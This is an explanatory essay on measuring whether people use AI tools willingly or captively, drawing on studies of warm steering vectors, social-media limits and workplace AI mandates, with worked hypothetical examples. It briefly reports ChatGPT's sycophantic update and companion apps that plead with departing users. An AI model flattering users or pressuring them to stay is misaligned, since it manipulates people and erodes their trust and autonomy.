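Psychologists distinguish liking something (the pleasure it gives) from wanting it (the drive to seek it out again). The two usually go together, but in addiction people can increasingly want something while enjoying it less. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether warm, friendly AI separates wanting from liking.

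Researchers made five versions of the language model Llama 3.1 70B by adding different amounts of a "steering vector", a fixed pattern of numbers, to its internal calculations. Adding the vector makes the model's replies more relationship-seeking, and subtracting it makes them more distant. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one version each, to talk with for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed personal matters and half politics. Another 1,506 people had only one session and answered questions again about a month later.

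Averaged over the month, people rated the warm versions 7.4 points out of 100 more engaging than the cold ones and 5.4 points more likeable, but not more helpful. The gap in engagement ratings shrank from 11 points in the first conversation to 4 in the twentieth, because people tired of the warm versions and came to like the cold ones more.

On measures of attachment, people who used the warm versions scored 6 points higher on feeling sad that the week's conversations were over, and 5.8 points higher on how likely they were to seek AI companionship in future. Sadness increased over the month with every version, but faster with the warm ones. A single session had no clear effect on interest in companionship a month later.

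Kirk and colleagues also looked at how each person changed, and found that 23% came to want the AI more while liking it less, which they describe as a sign of dependency forming. This figure means little by itself. Wanting rose for about 68% of people and liking fell for about 41%, so if the two changes had been unrelated, about 28% of people would have shown both. The actual share was lower, which means that liking and wanting tended to move together.

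The comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence. For every 23 people who used a warm version rather than a cold one, one more person showed the pattern of wanting more and liking less. For every 11 people who discussed personal matters with a warm version rather than politics with a cold one, one more person showed this pattern.

Sadness at the end of the week is an indirect measure of wanting, and it rose mainly in the final week, when people were about to lose the AI. The researchers paid people to come back, so attendance could not be used to measure wanting. At the end, people could spend some of their own time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did, with no difference on average between the warm and cold versions.

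People can also miss something they are glad to have used, and the study did not test whether they approved of wanting more. But a month with a warm version did not improve their emotional or social health compared with a cold one, so the stronger attachment brought no obvious benefit. Companies that train models on reactions to a single conversation may also overestimate how much people will value a warm manner after a month.

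### Limits that people set for themselves

Studies of social media can measure unwanted use more directly, by checking whether people restrict their own use. Someone who expects to use an app exactly as much as they want has no reason to set a limit, let alone pay for one.

In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) describe an experiment they ran in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults. They measured time spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Some participants could set daily limits that blocked an app once they reached them. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, so people were deciding about tomorrow's use rather than responding to temptation in the moment.

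Setting a limit on use was voluntary and unpaid, but 89% of those who had the option set one. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, they were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the limit-setting tool for another three weeks.

Allcott and colleagues also tested whether use was habit-forming by paying some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, and six weeks after the payments ended, it was still 12 minutes lower than in the control group. They combined the results in an economic model and estimated that self-control problems, made worse by habit, accounted for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day.

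The effect varied widely around the average. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. People can also use a product more than they want to and still value it overall. Allcott and colleagues put the cost of overuse at about $4.62 per person over three weeks, but cite estimates that individual platforms are worth tens or hundreds of billions of dollars a year to American users. Before the new feature, the man with the companion app also stayed too long but still gained overall.

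These estimates come from volunteers who responded to Facebook advertisements, and the surveys guided them through setting limits that matched their ideal use. A limit hidden in a settings menu would probably have had a smaller effect. *SwitchTube* (2026), which describes a tool for limiting video use, notes that stricter tools generally cut screen time more and that people can easily ignore the limits in Apple's Screen Time.

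People who don't set limits on their use of a product do not necessarily approve of how much they use it. In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott and colleagues found that people were partly unaware of their self-control problems. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026) cites a list of 14 studies that offered people a commitment with a penalty for breaking it. On average, only 22% accepted. It also cites research in which the people whose preferences changed most over time were the least likely to want a commitment.

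No similar experiment seems to have measured what chatbot users would pay for limits yet. Some researchers use questionnaires instead. *The Comparative Trap* (Zhang and Lee, 2026) surveyed 396 Chinese users and found more "problematic" use of generative AI among those who tended to compare themselves with others. But a questionnaire score does not measure how much of their use people would choose to cut.

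The closest study of self-imposed rules comes from a university programming course. Padiyath, Shen and Ericson (2026), in *Self-Regulated Personal Contracts as a Harm Reduction Approach to Generative AI*, asked 217 students to write their own rules for using AI and review them over 11 weeks. Nobody enforced the rules, and students received marks only for completing the exercise. Of the 185 who finished it, 58% said it had changed how they thought about using AI. Some students valued their rules but abandoned them under pressure. Padiyath and colleagues point out that keeping to the rules took self-control in hundreds of separate decisions.

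The students' rules also suggest that a time limit would suit chatbots less well than social media. A student might want three hours of explanation but regret ten seconds of copying an answer. Researchers could let people block particular uses, such as getting complete homework solutions, starting the next day, and then ask what they would pay to keep the block.

### What return visits can show

Return visits are still useful evidence about people who could easily switch to another assistant. Someone who has tried two free assistants and opens the same one on 20 later mornings has compared them and chosen again each time. They make that choice outside the conversation, so a teaser or plea at the end of a chat should influence it less than it influences session length.

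In an August 2025 post, OpenAI treats repeat visits as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. It also says that spending less time in the product is often a sign that it worked, and announces reminders to take a break during long sessions. After ChatGPT's sycophancy episode, OpenAI said it was also improving how it measures long-term usefulness, beyond whether people liked an answer in the moment.

OpenAI's interpretation of return visits is reasonable for someone who chose ChatGPT and knows the alternatives. It is weaker for people who return every day to a chatbot they have grown attached to, since Kirk and colleagues found that attachment can grow while enjoyment fades. A return after a month away is harder to explain as habit. Visits can also fall when a product improves, as in OpenAI's example of an AI agent that books a doctor's appointment without the user being in the app.

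Dismissing what users choose is also risky. OpenAI had good reasons to withdraw a model that its test users apparently liked, but a company that regularly overruled its users could justify almost any design as being for their own good. Someone who asks for help with every word of a message to an ex-partner may know from experience that they write badly when upset. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to someone else's judgement is not harmful in itself, and that the high ratings in their study could reflect a lasting human desire to defer.

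People also differ in what they want. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that a single default personality cannot suit 500 million weekly users. In the social media experiment, about 42% of participants did not want to change how much they used their phones, so a compulsory limit would have restricted many people against their wishes.

Considered preferences can be mistaken too. A student may decide in September never to ask AI for code, then find in November that a worked example helps them learn. Another may drop the same rule at two in the morning before a deadline and regret it the next day. Their usage logs would look the same, but a week later only the second student would be likely to want the rule back.

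## Measures that AI developers and deployers could use

An employer that requires staff to use an AI tool can find out whether they would choose it by lifting the requirement for some of them and seeing who keeps using it. This is one of seven measures drawn from the evidence. Each tests one of the four premises that link a system's wide use to the conclusion that it serves its users: the user chose the system, could easily have stopped using it, compared it with the relevant alternative, and judged the results correctly and approves of the use on reflection.

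| Measure | Formula | Premise | Tried so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release ratio | Share using the tool in a random group freed from the rule ÷ share using it among people still under the rule | The user chose it | On AI only in part, when a company lowered a quota |
| Use beyond the minimum | Users who exceed the minimum by more than 10% ÷ all active users under the rule | The user chose it | On AI, at the same company |
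| Newcomer gap | Share of existing users who stay − share of newcomers who pick the tool | Leaving was cheap | On health insurance |
| One-step exit | Share who leave when it takes one step − share who leave by the usual route | Leaving was cheap | A proposal, though phone companies have had to let customers keep their numbers |
| Value alone and together | Payment a user wants to stop alone, and payment the user wants if everyone stops | The alternative is the relevant one | On social media; on AI, only the payment to stop alone |
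| Adjusted override rate | Correct outputs that users override ÷ all correct outputs, at each level of stakes | The user judged the results correctly | On AI, only without the adjustment |
| Delayed rating | Average rating days later − average rating at once, for the same people and answers | The user judged correctly and approves | A proposal |

### Lifting the rule

Suppose a company requires 1,000 employees to use an assistant every week, then tells 200 of them, chosen at random, that they can stop. Three months later, 90% of the other 800 use the assistant weekly, compared with 54% of the 200. The release ratio is 54 ÷ 90 = 0.6, so about six in ten users would keep using the assistant without the rule, and the other four in ten use it only because of the rule.

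A software company can run a similar test on a default setting. Suppose 95% of customers keep an AI summary feature on when it comes switched on, but only 25% of a random group turn it on when it comes switched off. Then about 70% of customers accept whichever setting they find, and only 25% have shown that they want the feature.

Nobody seems to have run the full test on a compulsory AI tool. The closest case is the Chinese medical-device company that halved its query target, after which use fell by 30%. But branches chose when to adopt the lower target, and none dropped the target altogether.

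People may keep using AI after a rule requiring it ends, even if they don't want to. Some never reconsider, some share files with colleagues who still use the tool, and some don't believe they are exempt. Leaders who push AI can make workers feel watched, according to Anthropic research covered in *The underlying approach was to shift people's jobs toward the tasks* (Cawley, 2026). An employee who feels watched may keep sending queries just in case. The company could reduce these problems by exempting whole teams at random, having someone outside management announce it, and measuring again after six months. A company that wanted a flattering result could exempt people on paper while their managers kept asking about usage.

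Use beyond the required minimum is easier to measure because it needs no experiment. The measure is the share of active users who exceed the minimum by more than 10%, a margin that leaves out people who overshoot by accident. If the minimum is 100 queries a month and 150 of 500 active users send more than 110, the share is 30%. A high share may also come from a leaderboard, a heavy workload or a habit left over from an older target. A low share may only mean that few tasks suit the tool. Staff can inflate the result with pointless queries, so a company should count only original, work-related ones. Setting a very low minimum also lets managers inflate it.

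Pressure is a less likely explanation for AI use when people get no credit for it. *White-collar workers are quietly rebelling against AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports an MIT study that found some staff at over 90% of companies doing everyday work through their own chatbot accounts, often without permission. The figure counts companies rather than employees, and some of these workers may have been struggling with deadlines. But they wanted a chatbot enough to use one without telling their employer, whose usage log would not have recorded it.

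Use of optional features may also help distinguish trust from reluctant reliance, since quotas seldom cover them. Among people who used ChatGPT's business version at least monthly, 19% had never tried data analysis and 14% had never used the slower "reasoning" models, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Revealed Who's Actually Winning at AI*. Some may be doing the minimum, while others have no data to analyse. Employees can also comply superficially with AI directives and keep working as before, according to Workplace Insight's *Workers sabotage AI rollout as mistrust in the tech grows, survey finds*. A count of weekly users would include these employees.

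### Making it easier to leave

The newcomer gap compares new and existing users, as Handel did with employees choosing health plans. With AI, the main alternative explanation for a gap is learning. Anthropic found that people get better results the longer they use Claude, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*. Experienced staff may therefore have good reasons to keep a tool that newcomers would pass over, although Anthropic's finding could also arise because people who get poor results stop using Claude.

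Asking newcomers to choose again after six months with both tools would help to separate learning from inertia. An employer could artificially shrink the gap by installing the tool on every new laptop, so newcomers should have to pick a tool from a randomly ordered list with nothing preselected.

In a one-step exit test, a company gives a random group of users a button that cancels the product and copies their saved memory to a rival. If 9% of this group leave in a month, compared with 3% of users who have only the usual way to cancel, the difficulty of leaving was keeping about six in every 100 users. Some people already seem able to make this kind of transfer. Smith writes in *Measuring trust in consumer AI use* that many users who left ChatGPT for Claude took their "digital memory" with them.

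The button may remind people that they can leave, and some will leave on impulse. The company should therefore send both groups the same reminder, vary only the number of steps, and count how many people come back within a month. A small difference between the groups does not prove that people are content, since they may have no better alternative. Companies could also reduce the number who leave by hiding the button, or by pleading with users as companion apps do when people say goodbye.

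### Asking about everyone at once

Neither exit measure would detect a product market trap, because its users would stay even if leaving were free. To find one, researchers need the two payments that Bursztyn and colleagues asked students about. In their notation, the payment for stopping alone is *u*(1, *X*) − *u*(0, *X*), and the payment when everyone stops is *u*(1, *X*) − *u*(0, 0). Subtracting the second from the first leaves *u*(0, 0) − *u*(0, *X*), which is how much other people's use harms someone who doesn't use the product.

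The freelance designer wants $30 a month to stop alone and would pay $20 for everyone to stop, so the difference is 30 − (−20) = $50 a month.

Surveys on AI have asked how much people would want to be paid to stop using it while others continue, and the study of parents asked about a ban but didn't put a price on it. A negative answer may reflect a general dislike of technology, so researchers should also ask about a product such as maps. They also have to define who counts as "everyone" in a ban. A company could get a reassuring answer by asking designers about a ban only in their own office, since the designers would still have to compete with rivals who use AI. Researchers asking about AI at work should also specify whether deadlines would go back to what they were.

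### Checking whether users judge the results well

A raw override rate counts both sensible and needless corrections. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *h* the share of wrong outputs that users override, and *f* the share of correct outputs that they override. The overall override rate *o* is *eh* + (1 − *e*)*f*, so *f* = (*o* − *eh*)/(1 − *e*). If 10% of outputs are wrong, users override 80% of those, and the overall override rate is 17%, then *f* = (0.17 − 0.08)/0.9 = 10%.

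To find *e* and *h*, the company needs experts to grade a random sample of outputs without knowing what users did with them. It should calculate *f* separately for low and high stakes. A lawyer who rewrites 10% of correct contract clauses may just be careful, but a clerk who rejects 10% of correct spelling fixes probably has little trust in the tool. Needless overrides, like the railway signallers' interventions, are mainly evidence about trust and understanding, and do not show whether people would rather stop using the tool.

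When both *f* and *h* are low, users may not be checking at all. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August the company's AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their week to read everything their agents produced. Such an employee might override almost nothing because they lack the time to check.

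The agent's design also affects how often users interrupt it. Claude Code stops to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. If a new version asked more questions, users would probably need to interrupt it less, even if they trusted it no more. A company could also lower *f* by making overrides slow, or reduce it to zero by counting every accepted output as correct and every override as a system mistake.

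Delayed ratings test whether people still approve of an AI's help once they know how things turned out. The right delay depends on the task, since a day is enough to judge a recipe but a tax return may take months. Kirk and colleagues tracked users' opinions of an AI over four weeks, but the users rated new conversations rather than reconsidering old ones.

Missing replies are the main difficulty. Suppose 100 people give an answer a thumbs-up, 60 of them reply to a question a week later, and 45 of those still approve. That is 75% of those who replied, but the true figure for all 100 could be from 45% to 85%, depending on what the other 40 think. A company could make the result look better by asking only current subscribers, since the most disappointed users may have left. Ratings may also change because people forget details, or because good advice turned out badly by chance.

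### Two firms with 90% weekly use

Two hypothetical insurers, Alder and Birch, each require their 1,000 claims staff to use an AI assistant to draft at least 20 letters a month. Both firms report 90% weekly use, and at each firm nine in ten drafts are correct.

Each firm exempts 200 randomly chosen staff from the rule for three months. Half of them get a button that brings back the old letter templates, while the other half have to apply to the IT department for them. New recruits can choose either method. All the numbers in the table are invented.

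| Result | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly use under the rule | 90% | 90% |
| Weekly use among freed staff | 81% (ratio 0.9) | 36% (ratio 0.4) |
| Active users under the rule who exceed the minimum by more than 10% | 60% | 8% |
| Freed staff who stay, minus recruits who pick the assistant | 81 − 50 = 31 points | 36 − 34 = 2 points |
| Extra staff who leave when it takes one step | 2 points | 12 points |
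| Monthly payment that freed users want to stop alone | $40 | $12 |
| The same, if the whole department stops | $35 | −$10 |
| Correct drafts overridden on routine claims | 12% | 3% |
| Wrong drafts overridden | 85% | 20% |
| Rating out of 5 at once, then a week later | 4.3, then 4.2 | 4.3, then 3.1 |

Most of Alder's use is willing and most of Birch's is captive. The release ratio is the strongest evidence for this, but it would not have been enough by itself, because Alder's staff might have kept using the assistant out of inertia or because they had not noticed its mistakes. Both explanations are unlikely, since making it easier to stop using the assistant hardly changed anything, staff caught most of the wrong drafts, and their ratings held up after customers had replied.

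At Birch, the release ratio makes the assistant look more popular than it is. Four in ten users kept using it without the rule, but on average they would pay to have the whole department stop using it. Many may be using it only to keep pace with colleagues.

The newcomer gap would have wrongly suggested that reliance was reluctant at Alder rather than at Birch. The gap is large at Alder because experienced staff have learned to use the assistant well. A rise among Alder's recruits from 50% to 78% after six months would support this explanation. The gap is small at Birch because the rule kept people using the assistant, and few continued once it was removed. The override rate on correct drafts is also misleading, because Birch's staff override so few that they seem to trust the assistant, but they hardly read what it writes.

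Immediate ratings are identical at the two firms, and users at both would want to be paid to stop using the AI while others continued. Real results would be less clear. With only 100 people in each half of the freed group, even Birch's 12-point difference in departure rates could be due to chance.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

OpenAI and Anthropic regularly publish reports on how people use their products, mainly covering who uses AI, how much and for what. The reports' headline figures include none of the seven measures, though some of the data would help to calculate them.

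OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers only free and personal paid plans, not accounts that employers manage, with breakdowns by topic, region and age. People on these plans are more likely to have chosen ChatGPT than employees whose company bought it for them. But a freelancer may pay for a personal plan only to keep up with rivals, so the type of plan does not fully separate people who use ChatGPT willingly from those who feel they have to.

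OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* ranks business customers by output tokens per active user, which is roughly how much text and code its models generate for each person using them. In June, the top 10% of firms generated 8.3 times as many as typical firms, up from 2.6 times in January. OpenAI calls tokens "an imperfect measure of business value" but a useful proxy for depth of use. The measure doesn't separate employees who have to use AI from those who choose to, so a firm with a strict quota and a token leaderboard could reach the top 10% even if most of its staff wanted to stop using AI.

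*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studies 1,764 organisations six months after they bought ChatGPT Enterprise. Early-career workers sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average active user at the same firm. OpenAI suggests that these workers may have a comparative advantage in using AI. They may also have more tasks that suit it, or find it harder to refuse when a manager asks. The researchers did not know how many employees each role had, so they could not calculate what share of junior staff used ChatGPT at all. They acknowledge that surveys are better at capturing people who don't use AI and the barriers they face.

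Anthropic's Economic Index classifies conversations with Claude. In January, Anthropic (2026) introduced measures of the skills involved, the complexity of the task, Claude's autonomy, its success, and whether the purpose was work, education or personal. Purpose comes closest to measuring whether use is voluntary, because employers seldom require personal conversations. In June, Anthropic (2026) reported that personal conversations rise from about 35% of chats on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. People also use Claude for work on nights and weekends, but they could be enthusiastic or overworked.

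The June report also links survey answers from about 9,700 users to their records. In the survey, 86% said AI had made them faster and 69% said it had improved the quality of their work. But to reduce random error, Anthropic left out anyone with fewer than five sessions in the roughly three weeks it examined. This would exclude many people who had nearly given up on Claude, as well as employees who did only the minimum. Anthropic acknowledges that usage data "only carries so much information". Since it can already link answers to usage, it could learn a lot by adding one question about whether respondents' employers require them to use AI.

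Anthropic's interviews are more informative about captivity than its statistics are. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. According to a Chinese account of the findings, Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), 55% of the uses with a clear benefit raised the company's output and 19% cut its costs, while only 7% directly benefited employees. A tool can therefore be worth buying for a company even if the employees who use it gain little.

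Usage logs also don't show what people do after they leave the chatbot. In *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026) instead used browsing records from the home computers of over 200,000 American households. They predicted which households would adopt ChatGPT from how much of their 2021 browsing a chatbot could have replaced, and used these predictions to estimate ChatGPT's effects. Adoption led to much more leisure browsing but didn't change the time spent on productive tasks online, and the researchers concluded that ChatGPT had made those tasks quicker.

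If they are right, these households gained free time, which is better evidence of benefit than a message count. But the data do not show whether people were glad to spend that time browsing, and studies of social media suggest some would have preferred to spend it differently.

### Putting the measures into practice

Employees may not tell an employer the truth about AI. According to Huxiu, one executive in the Anthropic interviews found that staff would not say how much time AI saved them, because they wanted to spend the ten hours a week walking their dogs. Others exaggerate. Hale (2026) reports in *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* that workers feel pressure to use AI and misstate how much it helps them. Nearly a third of AI users hide their use from their employers, according to TechRadar's *Spend time humanizing the output... then shut up*. An employer therefore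 can't assume that employees' reports all err in the same direction.

Besides having an outside organisation run the survey, an employer can use coin tosses to keep individual answers private. Each employee tosses a coin in private. Those who get heads say "yes, I would stop if I could", and those who get tails answer truthfully. No one else can then tell whether a particular "yes" is truthful or came from the coin. If 70% say yes, about 50 points come from heads and 20 from the half who answered truthfully, so about 40% of staff would stop if they could. The coin tosses make the estimate much less precise. With 100 employees, the margin of error on that 40% would be about 18 points, so the method suits large workplaces better than small teams.

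Taking a tool away can hurt people who need it. A dyslexic employee may rely on an assistant to write emails, and a blind employee may use one to describe images. Lifting a requirement to use the tool is safer than removing access, because anyone who wants the tool can keep it. Experiments that do remove access should use volunteers, pay them, and let them drop out at any time. Voluntary participation will lose some of the people who value AI most, as in METR's second trial.

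A measure also loses its value when it becomes a target. OpenAI lets business customers compare their usage with that of the top firms, and its *From assistance to execution* (2026) urges leaders to close the gap. A manager could use the comparison to find teams that need training, or could turn it into a quota and end up with padded token counts like those at Amazon. The risk is greater where nobody has explained the tool's purpose, because a usage figure is an easy substitute for a vision. David Martin of Boston Consulting Group told Fortune (2026) that senior leaders are struggling to say what their vision for AI is.

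The seven measures would have the same problem if they became targets. If a manager's bonus depended on the release ratio, staff who were no longer required to use the AI would soon learn that they had better keep using it. A minimum override rate would produce pointless overrides. Anthropic makes a similar point about safety rules, warning that requiring people to approve every action an agent takes would slow them down without necessarily making them safer.

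A company can protect the measures by having them run by a team that doesn't sell or promote the tool, fixing the method and the date before seeing any results, and keeping individual results from line managers. It should also publish results that make the tool look bad.

### Why endorsed use does not prove alignment

Users could still be wrong about a system that does well on all seven measures. Suppose an AI financial adviser steers savers into a fund with high fees. They choose the adviser freely, could leave at any time, and rate it highly a year later because their savings have grown. They never see how much more they would have had in a cheaper fund, so someone with the relevant expertise has to check the advice. ChatGPT's sycophantic update also did well with the people who tested it.

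People can also be ambivalent after careful thought. In Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, an Israeli lawyer said AI saved time reviewing contracts but feared losing the ability to read them without it. Smith, of the survey company SurveyMonkey, reports that three in five Americans expect AI's impact to be both positive and negative, up from 35% a year earlier, and advises researchers to measure this ambivalence directly. The lawyer might endorse using AI for routine leases but not for unusual contracts, a difference that a single yes-or-no question about endorsement would not capture.

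Willing users can harm other people too. Workers in Anthropic's interviews described "Claude grenades", which Huxiu explains as long AI-written documents that heavy users pass on to colleagues. The sender may spend seconds on a document that takes each reader more than ten minutes to understand. If one person saves an hour and ten colleagues each lose ten minutes, the office loses 40 minutes overall, but the sender would still endorse the tool on every measure.

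In hiring, the people most affected by an AI system may not be its users. Smith reports that 61% of Americans would use AI to help them get a job, but only 25% trust it to evaluate candidates fairly. A recruiter's satisfaction with screening software is no evidence that it treats applicants well. A company therefore has to say whose goals it means before it calls a system aligned. Software that helps an insurer reject more claims may serve the insurer's goals but not those of its staff or customers.

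Captive use does not prove that a system is misaligned. A hospital might require doctors to check every prescription with software that looks for dangerous drug combinations. Some of this use is captive, because busy doctors might skip the check if they could, but the software still protects patients and saves doctors from mistakes they would regret. The salespeople who had to try a matching algorithm kept using it after the compulsory trial, so it also seems to have been a good tool.

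Requiring staff to use an AI tool mainly makes usage figures uninformative about whether the tool is good. Suppose half of all workplace AI tools serve their users well, and that when staff are free to choose, 80% of these good tools and 20% of the bad ones reach 90% weekly use. A tool that reaches 90% then has an 80% chance of being good. If employers make use compulsory, nearly all good and bad tools reach 90%, so the chance that such a tool is good stays at 50%. The employer would then have to judge the tool by its results. For a tool that checks prescriptions, these could include how many dangerous prescriptions it caught and how many safe ones it delayed.
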